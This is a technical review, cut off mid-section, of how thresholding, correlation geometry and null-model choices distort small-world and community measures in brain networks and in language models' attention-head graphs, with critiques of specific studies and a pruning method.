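Networks of different sizes are even harder to compare, because dividing by a random graph's value doesn't remove the effect of size and can create one. A ring in which every node connects to its ten nearest neighbours has a clustering coefficient of 0.67 with either 100 or 1,000 nodes. A random graph with the same average degree has a coefficient of about 0.10 with 100 nodes and 0.01 with 1,000. The clustering ratio is therefore 6.6 for the small ring and 67 for the large one, although both follow the same wiring rule. If density stays at 10%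 instead, so that nodes in the larger ring have 100 neighbours, the ratios are 6.6 and 7.4. In simulations by van Wijk and colleagues, fixing the density also removed most of the effect of size on clustering and path length, but not on every other measure.

A real map of human brain wiring had a small-world index of 7.84 when divided into 998 regions. Merging these into 66 larger regions lowered the index to 1.84. A simulation suggested that network size alone didn't explain the whole drop, but it relied on a guess about how brains are wired.

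A model with more attention heads could have a higher index than a smaller model for the same reason. The 25% density that Huang and colleagues use for language models should keep this effect small, but it also limits the clustering ratio to about 4. Researchers could instead hold $\log n/\log k$ constant, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $k$ the average degree, which approximates the path length of a random graph. A network of 100 nodes with an average degree of 10 would then match one of 1,024 nodes with an average degree of 32. Their densities would be 10% and 3%, because networks of different sizes can't match on both density and this ratio.

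### What happens when the threshold moves

Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015), in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, tested how much the choice of threshold matters, using resting-state scans of 50 men and 50 women. They divided each brain into 278 regions and compared the sexes at absolute thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, then at densities from 1% to 99%. When they first removed the average signal of the whole brain, a common but disputed step, women had longer paths than men at thresholds between 0.24 and 0.57, but shorter paths at 0.73 to 0.75 and at 0.82 to 0.88. Published studies have used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8, so two teams could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same scans.

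Results were steadier across densities than across absolute thresholds. Without the signal-removal step, the sex difference in clustering reversed direction in 76 regions across absolute thresholds, compared with 3 across densities. Some of the reversals are probably due to chance, given the number of tests. The participation coefficient was the least steady measure across densities, with reversals in 24 regions. *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters* also found it to be the measure most affected by thresholding, in recordings from scalp electrodes. Researchers use this coefficient to identify connector hubs, so findings about those hubs may depend on the choice of threshold.

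A less visible problem with density-based thresholds is that a difference in overall correlation strength can appear as a difference in network organisation. Van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, using scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 healthy controls. At a density of 15%, the patients' networks had higher global efficiency and slightly lower clustering, which researchers often interpret as a more random organisation. However, the patients' correlations were also 4.8% weaker on average. When the team left out the four patients with the weakest correlations and the four controls with the strongest, the difference in efficiency was no longer significant (p = 0.43). Random subsets of the same size usually still showed the difference.

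This happens because a noisy edge acts as a random shortcut, like the moved edges in Watts and Strogatz's ring. Matching the groups could still remove a real effect if the illness both weakens correlations and reorganises the network. To address this, the team split the scans of 466 healthy people in half and compared each person's two halves. The half with weaker correlations had higher efficiency and lower clustering, even though both halves came from the same brain, minutes apart.

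The same could happen with artificial networks if training strengthens or weakens correlations overall. The risk is greater with less data, because the effect depends on noise in the measured correlations. If tokens were independent, two unrelated nodes would typically have a measured correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative, over a passage of 256 tokens, but less than 0.005 over the 50,000 tokens that Li and colleagues use.

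### Why correlation produces clustering

The tendency of correlations to form triangles doesn't depend on noise. It comes from geometry, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, the angle between them is about 37 degrees. If Y and Z also have a correlation of 0.8, X and Z can be at most 74 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.28. As a formula,

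$$\rho_{XZ}\;\ge\;\rho_{XY}\,\rho_{YZ}-\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XY}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}=0.64-0.36=0.28$$

This is the lowest possible value. If X and Z are related only through Y, their correlation is the product of the X-Y and Y-Z correlations, 0.64. With a threshold of 0.6, the graph would then contain a triangle, although only two of the relationships are direct.

A carefully chosen threshold can sometimes remove the false edge, but Masuda and colleagues give two cases for which no single threshold works. In the first, the direct correlations are 0.7 and 0.6 and the indirect one is 0.4. In the second, the direct correlations are 0.4 and 0.3 and the indirect one is 0.2. A threshold low enough to keep the direct edge of 0.3 in the second case also keeps the indirect edge of 0.4 in the first.

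Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, measured how much small-world structure this creates from nothing. They simulated 100 nodes and connected each pair with a probability of 10%, so the wiring was completely random. At every time step, each node took a weighted sum of its own previous value and those of its neighbours, then added random noise. After 300 steps, they correlated the nodes' activity and kept as many of the strongest correlations as there were connections in the wiring. The two graphs had the same nodes and the same density:

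| | Wiring | Correlations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient | 0.1081 | 0.2355 | 2.18 |
| Path length | 2.157 | 2.308 | 1.07 |

Dividing 2.18 by 1.07 gives a small-world index of 2.04, for a system that has no small-world wiring at all.

The effect would remain with an infinitely long recording. For this kind of system, the correlations from such a recording follow from an exact formula, which Hlinka and colleagues used for the rest of their study. In a chain of three nodes with one of their settings, the formula gives a correlation of 0.30 for each connected pair and 0.20 for the two ends. In a larger system, once the threshold drops below the correlations of the direct pairs, such indirect pairs are the next to become edges, and each closes a triangle.

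They varied the system size, wiring density, coupling strength and threshold, with 20 random wirings for each combination. For the vast majority of settings, the index was above 1 in all 20 wirings. It generally rose as the correlation graph became sparser, and reached the hundreds in some very sparse graphs. Many of those graphs were disconnected, but the index still reached about 10 in connected ones. The effect was usually weakest when the correlation graph had the same density as the wiring, as in the first example, because the threshold then removed most of the indirect pairs, but nobody knows how dense the wiring is in a brain.

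Hlinka and colleagues argue that a small-world correlation graph is weak evidence of small-world wiring, since random wiring produces one too. They don't dispute that brains have small-world wiring. Their systems were linear and had no layers, so the exact numbers don't apply to a trained network. The cause probably does, because the limits on correlations among three variables hold for any data. They expect the same problem in correlations that don't come from time series, which would include correlations between an image classifier's units over a set of pictures.

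In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that thresholding can also produce hubs in a model with almost no structure. Every pair of nodes receives a number from a bell curve, and any pair whose number exceeds a threshold gets an edge. The numbers of two pairs that share a node have a correlation of $\rho$, which is the same as giving each node a random "sociability" that affects all its pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 nodes, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the threshold keeps 10% of pairs. A node of average sociability then has about 69 edges, compared with about 370 for a node two standard deviations above average and about 4 for a node two below. The threshold exaggerates smooth differences in sociability, so the nodes with the most edges look like a separate kind.

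These graphs also had short paths and far more triangles than random graphs, but they had no communities, and their clustering coefficient fell towards zero as the number of nodes grew. The model isn't meant for correlation matrices, because its values don't have to satisfy the constraints that correlations do. So the two studies describe separate effects. Thresholding alone can account for hubs and some triangles, and the geometry of correlations adds clustering.

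### What a null model holds fixed

Researchers usually address such problems by comparing the graph with a null model, but each null model can rule out only some explanations.

| Null model | What stays fixed | What a clear difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Number of nodes and edges | Density alone doesn't explain the measure |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Number of nodes and edges, and every node's degree | Density and hubs together don't explain it |
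| Shuffled weights | Which edges exist, and the set of weights | It matters where the strong edges are |
| Phase-randomised activity | How each node's own activity varies over time | At least some nodes are related |
| Random correlation matrix | The limits on correlations, and chosen properties such as their average | The geometry of correlations doesn't explain it |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Training made the difference |

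Even the first two null models can give quite different results. The average clustering coefficient is 0.36 over all graphs with six nodes and seven edges, but 0.21 over the 54 that also keep each node's degree. The six-node graph is therefore either 2.2 or 3.7 times as clustered as the null average. In Hlinka and colleagues' simulations, the stricter null model lowered the small-world index instead of raising it. The networks still counted as small-world, because edge swapping treats edges as independent, while correlations constrain one another.

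Shuffling weights suits graphs in which the architecture fixes the edges. In a layered network, the shuffle has to stay within each layer of weights, or it also changes the architecture.

To randomise phases, a program splits each node's activity into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The new signal is as smooth or jittery as the old one but is unrelated to the other nodes. For data without an order, such as a set of images, shuffling the images separately for each unit has the same effect. Either way, the null model consists of unrelated nodes. Hlinka and colleagues point out that randomly wired systems would also differ from it, since their nodes do influence one another. A significant result therefore shows that there are relationships between nodes, but not that they form a small world. Using the same random shifts for every node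 doesn't help, because it leaves every correlation unchanged and so produces the same graph.

Null models for correlation matrices are the most direct way to account for the false triangles that correlations produce, but they are hard to design for a brain. The amount of false clustering depends on the density and strength of the underlying connections, and researchers usually use correlations because they can't measure either. In 2012, Hlinka and colleagues called the design of a suitable test an open problem.

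This is much easier in artificial networks because researchers know the weights. They can randomise them, feed in the same text or images, and build a new correlation graph with the same steps and threshold. Any clustering that comes from the inputs, the layers or the geometry of correlations will then appear in the null model too. To randomise the weights, researchers can use an untrained copy of the network or shuffle the trained weights within each layer. An untrained copy suits claims about training, but its correlations may be stronger or weaker overall than the trained network's, which brings back the problem with fixed densities. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the trained weights but can push activity outside its normal range. A result that holds against both is much more convincing than one that holds only against rewired edges.

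### Communities that depend on the rest of the network

Community detection has its own hidden threshold. The resolution limit of modularity, which merges neighbouring groups in the ring of 30, follows from a simple condition. Merging communities $a$ and $b$ raises $Q$ whenever

$$2m\,e_{ab}>\gamma\,K_aK_b$$

where $e_{ab}$ is the number of edges between them, $K_a$ and $K_b$ are their total degrees, and $m$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. Each group in the ring has five fully connected nodes and one edge to either side, so its total degree is 22 and the right-hand side is $22^2=484$ at $\gamma=1$. With 30 groups, $2m$ is 660, and merging neighbours pays. With 20 groups, $2m$ is 440, and it doesn't. The groups are identical in both rings, and so are the links between them. Whether two groups count as one community depends on how many others there are elsewhere in the graph.

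A larger model may therefore seem to have coarser communities than a smaller one only because it has more nodes. This is one reason the value of $\gamma$ matters for communities of attention heads.

The other difficulty is that many different divisions have almost the same score. In the ring of 30, there are two ways to merge all the groups in pairs, and both score 0.888. Undoing one merger lowers the score by only 0.0008. There are about 1.86 million ways to merge some neighbouring pairs and leave the other groups alone, and all of them score between 0.876 and 0.888. An algorithm that searches for the highest $Q$ will return one of these divisions, and a slightly different graph or random seed may give another.

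Researchers can deal with this by running the algorithm many times and recording how often each pair of nodes ends up in the same community. In the ring, nodes within a group would always be together, but which groups were paired would vary. Repeated runs don't solve the resolution limit, because every run has the same bias. Participation coefficients also need to be checked across repeated runs.

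### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for an arbitrary threshold is to try many thresholds and show the whole curve, or to average the measure over a range. This can expose reversals like those in the study of men and women, but it doesn't remove a bias that is present at every threshold. Among the schizophrenia patients, van den Heuvel and colleagues found the effect of weak correlations across nearly the whole range from 1% to 35%, and Hlinka and colleagues' random systems looked small-world at almost any density. Researchers also have to choose the range, which can be as arbitrary as choosing a single threshold.

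Weighted measures avoid the cut-off altogether. Fardet, Giannakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Revising clustering and small-worldness in brain networks*, argue that an edge with almost no weight should have almost no effect. Several popular versions of the weighted clustering coefficient fail this test because they still count a node's edges. One that passes, by Zhang and Horvath, uses only the weights:

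$$C_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq l}w_{ij}\,w_{il}\,w_{jl}}{w_{\max}\sum_{j\neq l}w_{ij}\,w_{il}}$$

Suppose noise adds an edge of weight 0.01 between nodes 1 and 5 of the six-node graph, where all other edges have weight 1. Node 1 now has three neighbours, and only one of the three pairs of neighbours is connected, so its unweighted clustering drops from 1 to 0.33. Its weighted clustering drops only to 0.98.

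Fardet and colleagues tested the effect of thresholds on artificial networks to which they had added false edges. The weights of true and false edges overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. The choice of threshold strongly affected measures that count edges but hardly affected fully weighted ones. When they took weights and directions into account in real maps of nervous systems, some of the maps no longer qualified as small-world.

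Weighted measures still depend on the network's size and overall strength, as van Wijk and colleagues point out. They also don't fix the triangle problem, because an indirect correlation of 0.64 becomes an edge of weight 0.64. Most weighted measures can't handle negative correlations either.

Partial correlation tackles indirect edges directly. It measures how X and Z vary together after subtracting what other nodes predict about each of them. With one other node, the formula is

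$$\rho_{XZ\mid Y}=\frac{\rho_{XZ}-\rho_{XY}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XY}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}}$$

If X and Z are related only through Y, the numerator is $0.64-0.8\times0.8=0$, and the false edge disappears.

Controlling for all the other nodes at once requires more samples than nodes, and in practice many more. Some existing datasets on language models are too small for this. Zheng and colleagues' graph of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 nodes, but none of their passages is longer than 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues have about 50,000 tokens for 1,024 attention heads, which should be enough.

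Partial correlation can also create edges between unrelated units. Suppose X and Z are unrelated but both feed into Y, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with Y. Their partial correlation given Y is then −0.96, because once Y is known, a high X implies a low Z. Units in a neural network add up signals from earlier layers, so this may be a serious problem if a graph includes several layers.

A compromise is to control for one node at a time. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues, 2018) defines a node's clustering by how strongly its neighbours are related after removing the influence of that node alone. The measure needs no threshold and far less data than a full partial correlation. In brain scans, it declined with age more clearly than ordinary clustering measures did. That is encouraging but doesn't prove the measure right, since nobody knows how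 much clustering really changes with age.

### Using every threshold at once

Persistent homology, a method from topology, records the thresholds at which the shape of the graph changes, whereas a sweep calculates a measure at each threshold. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) applied a fast version of persistent homology to image classifiers in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*.

The method correlates the activity of every pair of hidden neurons over a set of images and drops the signs. All neurons start out connected to one another. As the threshold rises, edges disappear from the weakest up, and each removal either breaks a loop or splits off a piece of the graph. With correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64 among three neurons, the loop breaks at 0.64 and the graph falls apart at 0.8. The method stores these thresholds in two sorted lists, one for loops and one for pieces. The distance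 between two networks is the difference between their lists, entry by entry. The calculation needs little more than sorting, so it takes about a second for graphs with thousands of nodes and millions of edges.

For each of three image collections, they trained 80 networks: 20 with no measures against overfitting, and 20 with each of three common techniques (batch normalisation, dropout and a penalty on large weights). All four groups were equally accurate. An algorithm then sorted the 80 networks into four clusters without any information about how they had been trained. Purity, the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their cluster, was 0.78 for handwritten digits, 0.87 for pictures of clothing and 0.88 for colour photographs. Clustering the raw correlation matrices gave a purity of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.51, and random clusters of equal size would give about 0.35.

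The paper's second test used separate graphs for each class of image, such as all the sevens, to try to recover the ten classes. Purity was between 0.46 and 0.57. The paper gives 0.1 as the score for random clustering, but purity counts the most common class in each cluster, so random clusters of equal size would score about 0.2. The result is still well above 0.2.

The correlation graphs clearly carry information about how a network was trained and what it is processing, but that information may not lie in their shape. The raw matrices were a weak baseline because neuron 5 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in another, while sorted lists don't depend on the numbering. The lists also contain every correlation in the graph. In the digit networks, which have 192 hidden neurons, all but 191 of the 18,336 pairwise correlations go into the list for loops. That list is therefore almost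 the same as a sorted list of all the correlations, and two networks can be far apart simply because one has stronger correlations overall. Comparing plain sorted correlations would have tested whether the shape matters, but Songdechakraiwut and Wu didn't include that baseline.

The method also detects only loops and separate pieces, so it can't identify communities or hubs. It avoids the need to choose a threshold but doesn't remove the indirect correlations.

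### A checklist for reading a study

- Did the researchers use an absolute or a density-based threshold, and does the result hold over a wide range of values?
- Do the networks they compare have the same number of nodes, the same density and similar average correlations?
- Did the graph stay in one piece, and if not, how did they treat pairs with no path?
- Do they give clustering and path length separately, along with the values for the null model?
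- If the edges are correlations, does the null model also consist of correlations, or only of rewired edges?
- If they credit training, did they put an untrained network through the same steps?
- How many independent samples are behind each correlation, compared with the number of nodes?
- Do the communities survive repeated runs and other values of $\gamma$?

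## Is the activity of trained models organised as a small world?

In an early study, *Topographic property of backpropagation artificial neural network*, Chen, Lu and He trained networks with one hidden layer to classify small colour photographs, then treated the hidden units as nodes. Modularity was high, as in the human brain, and so was local efficiency (the efficiency of the graph formed by a node's neighbours, a measure similar to clustering). Global efficiency was about the same as in a random network. They concluded that the units form tight local groups but don't cooperate globally. However, a small-world network is usually defined as having high clustering and paths about as short as a random graph's, so their result fits a small world. During training, both kinds of efficiency were lowest when the network had high accuracy without overfitting.

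Huang and colleagues report roughly the opposite for language models, where the small-world index rises as the model improves. They started from a 2012 study by Nicolas Langer and colleagues, which linked higher scores on Raven's matrices (a test of abstract pattern completion) to higher clustering and shorter paths in people's functional brain networks.

Larger samples haven't supported that link well. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, analysed four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total. General intelligence was not significantly associated with global efficiency or small-world propensity (a relative of the small-world index) in any dataset, but it was associated with clustering in two. One of the first studies to connect IQ with short functional paths had only 19 participants, and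 a later one with 1,096 found no association with path length, efficiency or clustering. The results may differ for anatomical networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence*, found higher global efficiency in the more intelligent of two groups, though with only 79 adults. There is therefore no firm human result to compare language models with, and the evidence from the models has to be judged separately.

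### From query vectors to a graph

Huang and colleagues used 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a set of puzzles in which a model must work out a hidden rule. Half came from Level 1, where the rules concern the attributes of objects, and half from Level 2, where the rules are spatial. The team left out Levels 3 and 4 because open models often fail on them.

For each attention head, the average query vectors form a table with one row per question and, in most of these models, 128 columns. The team reduced each table to the directions that account for 99% of its variation, then compared pairs of heads using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the columns in each reduced table so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the questions. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, producing a list of correlations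 $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ between the two heads.

The similarity of heads $i$ and $j$ is then

$$S_{ij}=\sum_q \frac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_q}{1-\rho_q}$$

A correlation of 0.9 adds 1.47 to the sum and a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.55, so strong correlations count for more. The strongest 25% of pairs become edges, which all have equal weight in the index.

### The index rises as the loss falls

Huang and colleagues measure performance by the loss per token on the correct answers (the negative log-likelihood), so lower is better. They followed Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions, through seven points in its training:

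| Training step | Level 1 loss | Level 1 index | Level 2 loss | Level 2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 11,000 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 30,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 113,000 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

On Level 2, this is the difference between giving the right token a typical probability of 44% and one of 69%.

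They also compared six finished models. The head counts below come from the models' published configurations:

| Model | Attention heads | Level 1 loss | Level 1 index | Level 2 loss | Level 2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,600 | 0.08 | 1.82 | 0.24 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 0.09 | 1.59 | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.11 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
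| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

The models rank in the same order at both levels, and those with lower loss always have a higher index. The team saw the same trend in graphs built from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

### Many of the values are below 1

A network usually counts as a small world if its small-world index is above 1. Llama-3.2-1B does not meet this standard on either level. Neither does Pythia for most of its training, although its loss falls substantially during that time. The other five finished models have indices between 1.19 and 1.82.

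The low index of 0.46 is also odd in itself, because it means that the heads were probably only about half as clustered as in the rewired graphs. At this density, the index is mostly a clustering ratio. The 25% of pairs that are linked are one step apart and the rest are at least two steps apart, so efficiency is at most $0.25+0.75/2=0.625$. Random graphs of this size usually come close to that maximum, so the real graph's efficiency can hardly be higher than theirs.

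Correlations usually raise clustering, but less so here because each head has many directions. Head A can match head B in some directions and B can match head C in others, without A and C being related. A head with many directions can therefore have many edges but few triangles.

The standard deviations across the three random seeds add to the doubt. At step 4,000, the Level 2 index has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Since the index can't be negative, those figures are possible only if it was above 1.2 for one seed and close to zero for the other two. Either the index is very unstable early in training, or the paper reports the standard deviations in different units from the means. For the finished models, the Level 2 standard deviations are smaller, between 0.07 and 0.18. The gap between the largest and smallest model therefore looks real, but the gap between Qwen3-8B and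 Llama-3-8B looks like chance variation between seeds.

### Size and training time

The six models rank in the same order by index as by size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so any measure that grows with size would correlate with the losses in the same way. The two 8B models are the only pair of about equal size, and on Level 2 their indices are 1.60 and 1.59.

The number of attention heads alone can't explain the pattern. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers of 32 heads, yet the larger model has the higher index on both levels. Llama-3-8B also has a higher index than Qwen3-4B, despite having fewer heads. These comparisons support Huang and colleagues by ruling out the simplest artefact, but total size could still explain the pattern.

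Pythia's size stays the same throughout training, which avoids this problem, but any property that drifts steadily in one direction during training will correlate with the falling loss. A better test is whether the loss and the index change at the same time, and mostly they don't. On Level 2, more than half of the total fall in loss happened between steps 65,000 and 71,000, but only 5% of the index's total rise did. Almost half of the index's rise came after step 71,000, when the loss barely changed. On Level 1, the loss fell most between steps 30,000 and 65,000, when the index rose by 0.01. Seven checkpoints are too few to be sure, but the fall in loss and the rise in the index look like separate trends.

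### The choice of density and the effect of chance

Huang and colleagues chose the 25% density after trying several, because it was "a consistent setting for comparing SWI across model families". They don't report the results at the other densities. If "consistent" means that the index tracked performance best at 25%, the choice helped to produce the finding. Brain studies often report results across the whole range. *Prediction of Biological Motion Perception Performance from Intrinsic Brain Network Regional Efficiency*, for example, reports small-world organisation at every density from 3% to 52%. The range in which small-world organisation appears can differ considerably between studies. *Analyzing the association between functional connectivity of the brain and intellectual performance* found it at correlation thresholds of 0.05 to 0.20, whereas earlier work found it at 0.3 to 0.5.

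Canonical correlation analysis, the similarity measure, finds sizeable correlations even between unrelated heads because it searches for the best-matching combinations of directions. In random data with 50 directions per head, the largest correlation would be about 0.66 with 400 questions and 0.87 with 200. With 100 directions per head and 200 questions, it would be exactly 1. The separate results for each level presumably rest on 200 questions each, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many directions they kept per head.

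Because the formula adds the correlations instead of averaging them, a head with more directions tends to look more similar to every other head. This resembles the "sociability" that produced hubs in the simulations of Cantwell and colleagues. The degree-preserving null model accounts for the extra edges such heads receive, but it can't recover structure that those edges obscure. If similarity depended only on the number of directions, the graph's degrees would permit only one wiring, so its rewired versions would be identical to it and the index would be exactly 1. Llama-3.2-1B, the model with the lowest index, is also the only one of the six whose query vectors have 64 numbers instead of 128, so its graph isn't strictly comparable with the others.

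Huang and colleagues report no results for shuffled questions or an untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the graph comes from chance, the architecture or the text. Pythia's developers released its untrained weights, but the earliest checkpoint in the study had already been trained on 8 billion tokens. Li and colleagues used a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights as a control for their weight-based graph.

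### Which heads matter most

An index for a whole model doesn't describe individual heads, so Huang and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes important heads from the rest. To estimate a head's importance, they treat its output as multiplied by a factor of 1 and calculate how fast the loss would change if that factor changed slightly. This takes little compute, but it measures the effect of a tiny change, which may be a poor guide to the effect of disabling the head completely.

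They then divided the graph into communities with the Louvain method and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of its edge weight that stays within its own community. The bridge score is the weighted participation coefficient. In Llama-3.2-3B, the only model for which they report this comparison, they set the top 25% of heads by importance against the rest:

| | Most important 25% | Other 75% |
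|---|---|---|
| Low bridge score (at or below the median) | 89.3% | 36.9% |
| High core score (above the median) | 49.4% | 23.8% |

The difference in bridge scores is very large, and chance is not a plausible explanation for either row. However, the second row adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two scores measure nearly the same thing when a head has most of its weight in its own community. For example, a head with 90% of its weight in one community must have a bridge score between 0.18 and 0.19.

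The core figures also don't match their definition. About half of all heads should have a core score above the median, but the figures for the two groups combine to only 30%. The bridge figures combine to 50%, as expected. Unless many heads tie at exactly the median, the paper must have used a different cut-off for the core score.

The published formula also gives a head with no edges a bridge score of 1, the maximum, even though it connects nothing. A graph that keeps the strongest quarter of pairs can leave up to half of its heads without edges. Some of the "bridges" among the unimportant heads may therefore be heads that resemble no others.

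Neuroscientists would have expected a different result, because they often consider connector hubs, which link communities, especially important. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something closer to that view in artificial networks. They trained recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another, on a memory task while encouraging the connections to follow the distances between human brain regions. Clustering and the average participation coefficient rose together, mostly before the networks had mastered the task.

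The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an edge between two attention heads means only that their queries vary in similar ways. A head with a high bridge score resembles heads in several communities, but it doesn't necessarily pass information between them.

### What pruning tests

Pruning offers something closer to an experiment. If core and bridge scores identify the heads that matter, then sparing those heads should do less damage. The method of Huang and colleagues, Small-World Allocation, first converts both scores to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, written $\tilde B_i$ and $\tilde C_i$. Each head's priority for pruning is

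$$p_i=\tilde B_i\,(1-\tilde C_i)$$

A head at the 80th percentile for bridging and the 20th for core has a priority of 0.64, while one with the ranks reversed has 0.04. The average priority in a layer determines what share of its weights to remove, including feed-forward weights. Each head's priority then determines its share of the attention cuts. Two existing methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, select the specific weights to remove.

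The team compared this allocation with equal cuts in every layer and with two other ways of distributing them, FARMS and ATP. Their main measure was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower for a better model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The combined method had the lowest perplexity for all six models, whether it removed 50% or 70% of the weights. These are the results for Qwen3-8B at 70%:

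| How the cuts are distributed | With SparseGPT | With Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 30.05 | 71.10 |
| FARMS | 25.13 | 65.46 |
| ATP | 28.93 | 57.31 |
| Head scores only | 40.07 | 97.55 |
| Layer scores only | 30.31 | 58.29 |
| Head and layer scores | 20.10 | 52.56 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that both parts of the method contribute, because removing either makes it worse. But the head scores alone give worse results than equal cuts. With SparseGPT, adding the scores to equal layer budgets raises perplexity by 10, while adding them to the method's own layer budgets lowers it by 10. That is hard to explain if the scores only pick out the important heads. The combined method works as a pruning technique, but its success is only mixed support for the idea behind it. Random head scores with the same spread would be a useful comparison.

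The method doesn't seem to depend on reasoning questions. With graphs built from school mathematics, science or general knowledge questions, the allocation still reduced the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B pruned by 70% from 71 to about 50. The gains on other tests were smaller or harder to interpret. On seven multiple-choice tests, the allocation raised the score of Llama-3-8B pruned by 70% with Wanda from 27.6% to 37.9%, but random guessing would score about 36%. On "fill" grid puzzles, Qwen3-8B pruned by 50% with the allocation produced a grid of the wrong shape in 29% of tasks, compared with 34% for plain SparseGPT and 6% before pruning.

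These results don't show that small-world organisation causes good performance. Pruning with the scores left models with a higher index, but the index and performance often changed by very different amounts. When Qwen3-8B was pruned by 50% with SparseGPT, adding head scores to layer scores reduced perplexity from 15.1 to 12.1 but raised the index only from 0.91 to 0.92. In Qwen3-14B, the full method raised the index from 0.80 to 1.14, but accuracy on the seven tests improved by one percentage point.

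After pruning, the models' ranking by small-world index also no longer matches their ranking by accuracy. At 50% pruning, Llama-3.2-3B has a slightly higher index than Qwen3-14B (0.84 against 0.80) but lower accuracy (45.5% against 57.1%). Qwen3-14B's index had fallen by more than half, and by the usual standard the model was no longer a small world, yet it still answered far better than chance. To test whether the index affects accuracy, researchers would need to change the index while keeping the amount and location of the damage the same.

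### Small worlds of tokens and reasoning steps

Other recent studies apply the term to graphs of what a model processes rather than graphs of its parts. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) split a model's written solutions into lines, averaged the hidden states over each line and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node, and an edge connects two nodes when a line in one is followed by a line in the other. One node might contain additions, and another might contain lines in which the model rechecks its work. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason at length from a stronger model's solutions, had a small-world index about six times that of its base model.

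A good part of that gap may come from repetition. The base model's graphs mostly had no loops, and a chain of steps that never returns has no triangles, so its index is zero. A model that writes more and revisits the same kinds of step will form triangles even if the steps come in random order. Recomputing the index after shuffling the lines would test this. Minegishi and colleagues also appear to mix units, because they measure path length as a distance between cluster centres but compare it with a random-graph formula that counts steps. If so, doubling all the hidden-state values would halve the index without changing any edges.

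Sayeedi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, used tokens as nodes and connected two tokens if the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeded a threshold. In deep layers, a path of fewer than six steps often linked even tokens with very different meanings, which Sayeedi presents as proof of a small world. But random graphs also have short paths, and the study reports neither clustering nor a comparison with random graphs. Its results are also inconsistent. For layer 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a threshold of 0.81, 7.5% of the chosen pairs are connected by a path in one set of results and 92.4% in another. The distance between the tokens doesn't explain the difference, because in a third set 88.6% of pairs are still connected when the tokens are 250 positions apart.

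The clearest negative example concerns weights rather than activity. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) trained eleven kinds of recurrent network on three decision tasks, using different combinations of constraints from the mouse brain. Some developed connections with a small-world index of 1.5 to 2.5, but the index stayed close to 1 for the kind with the highest accuracies they quote (98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1%).

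## Does small-world or modular wiring help a network learn?

The small-world indices of trained language models come from graphs measured after training, so they can't show whether the structure helped the models learn. Other researchers choose the wiring themselves, or push training towards a certain kind of wiring, and then measure how well the network learns. Their results are relevant to three claims: that a network with small-world or modular wiring can learn well, that it learns well because of this wiring, and that ordinary training produces such wiring without outside pressure. High accuracy supports only the first claim. Testing the second requires a comparison with networks that have the same number of weights and the same density but differently arranged connections.

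### Building a network from a graph

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020). Jiaxuan You and three co-authors generated thousands of graphs, turned each one into an image classifier and compared the classifiers' errors.

Their method relies on what they call a relational graph, in which one node stands for the same unit in every layer. An edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ means that unit $i$ sends its activation to unit $j$ in the next layer, and unit $j$ sends its activation to unit $i$ in the next layer. Every node also has an edge to itself. Each layer is then one round of messages:

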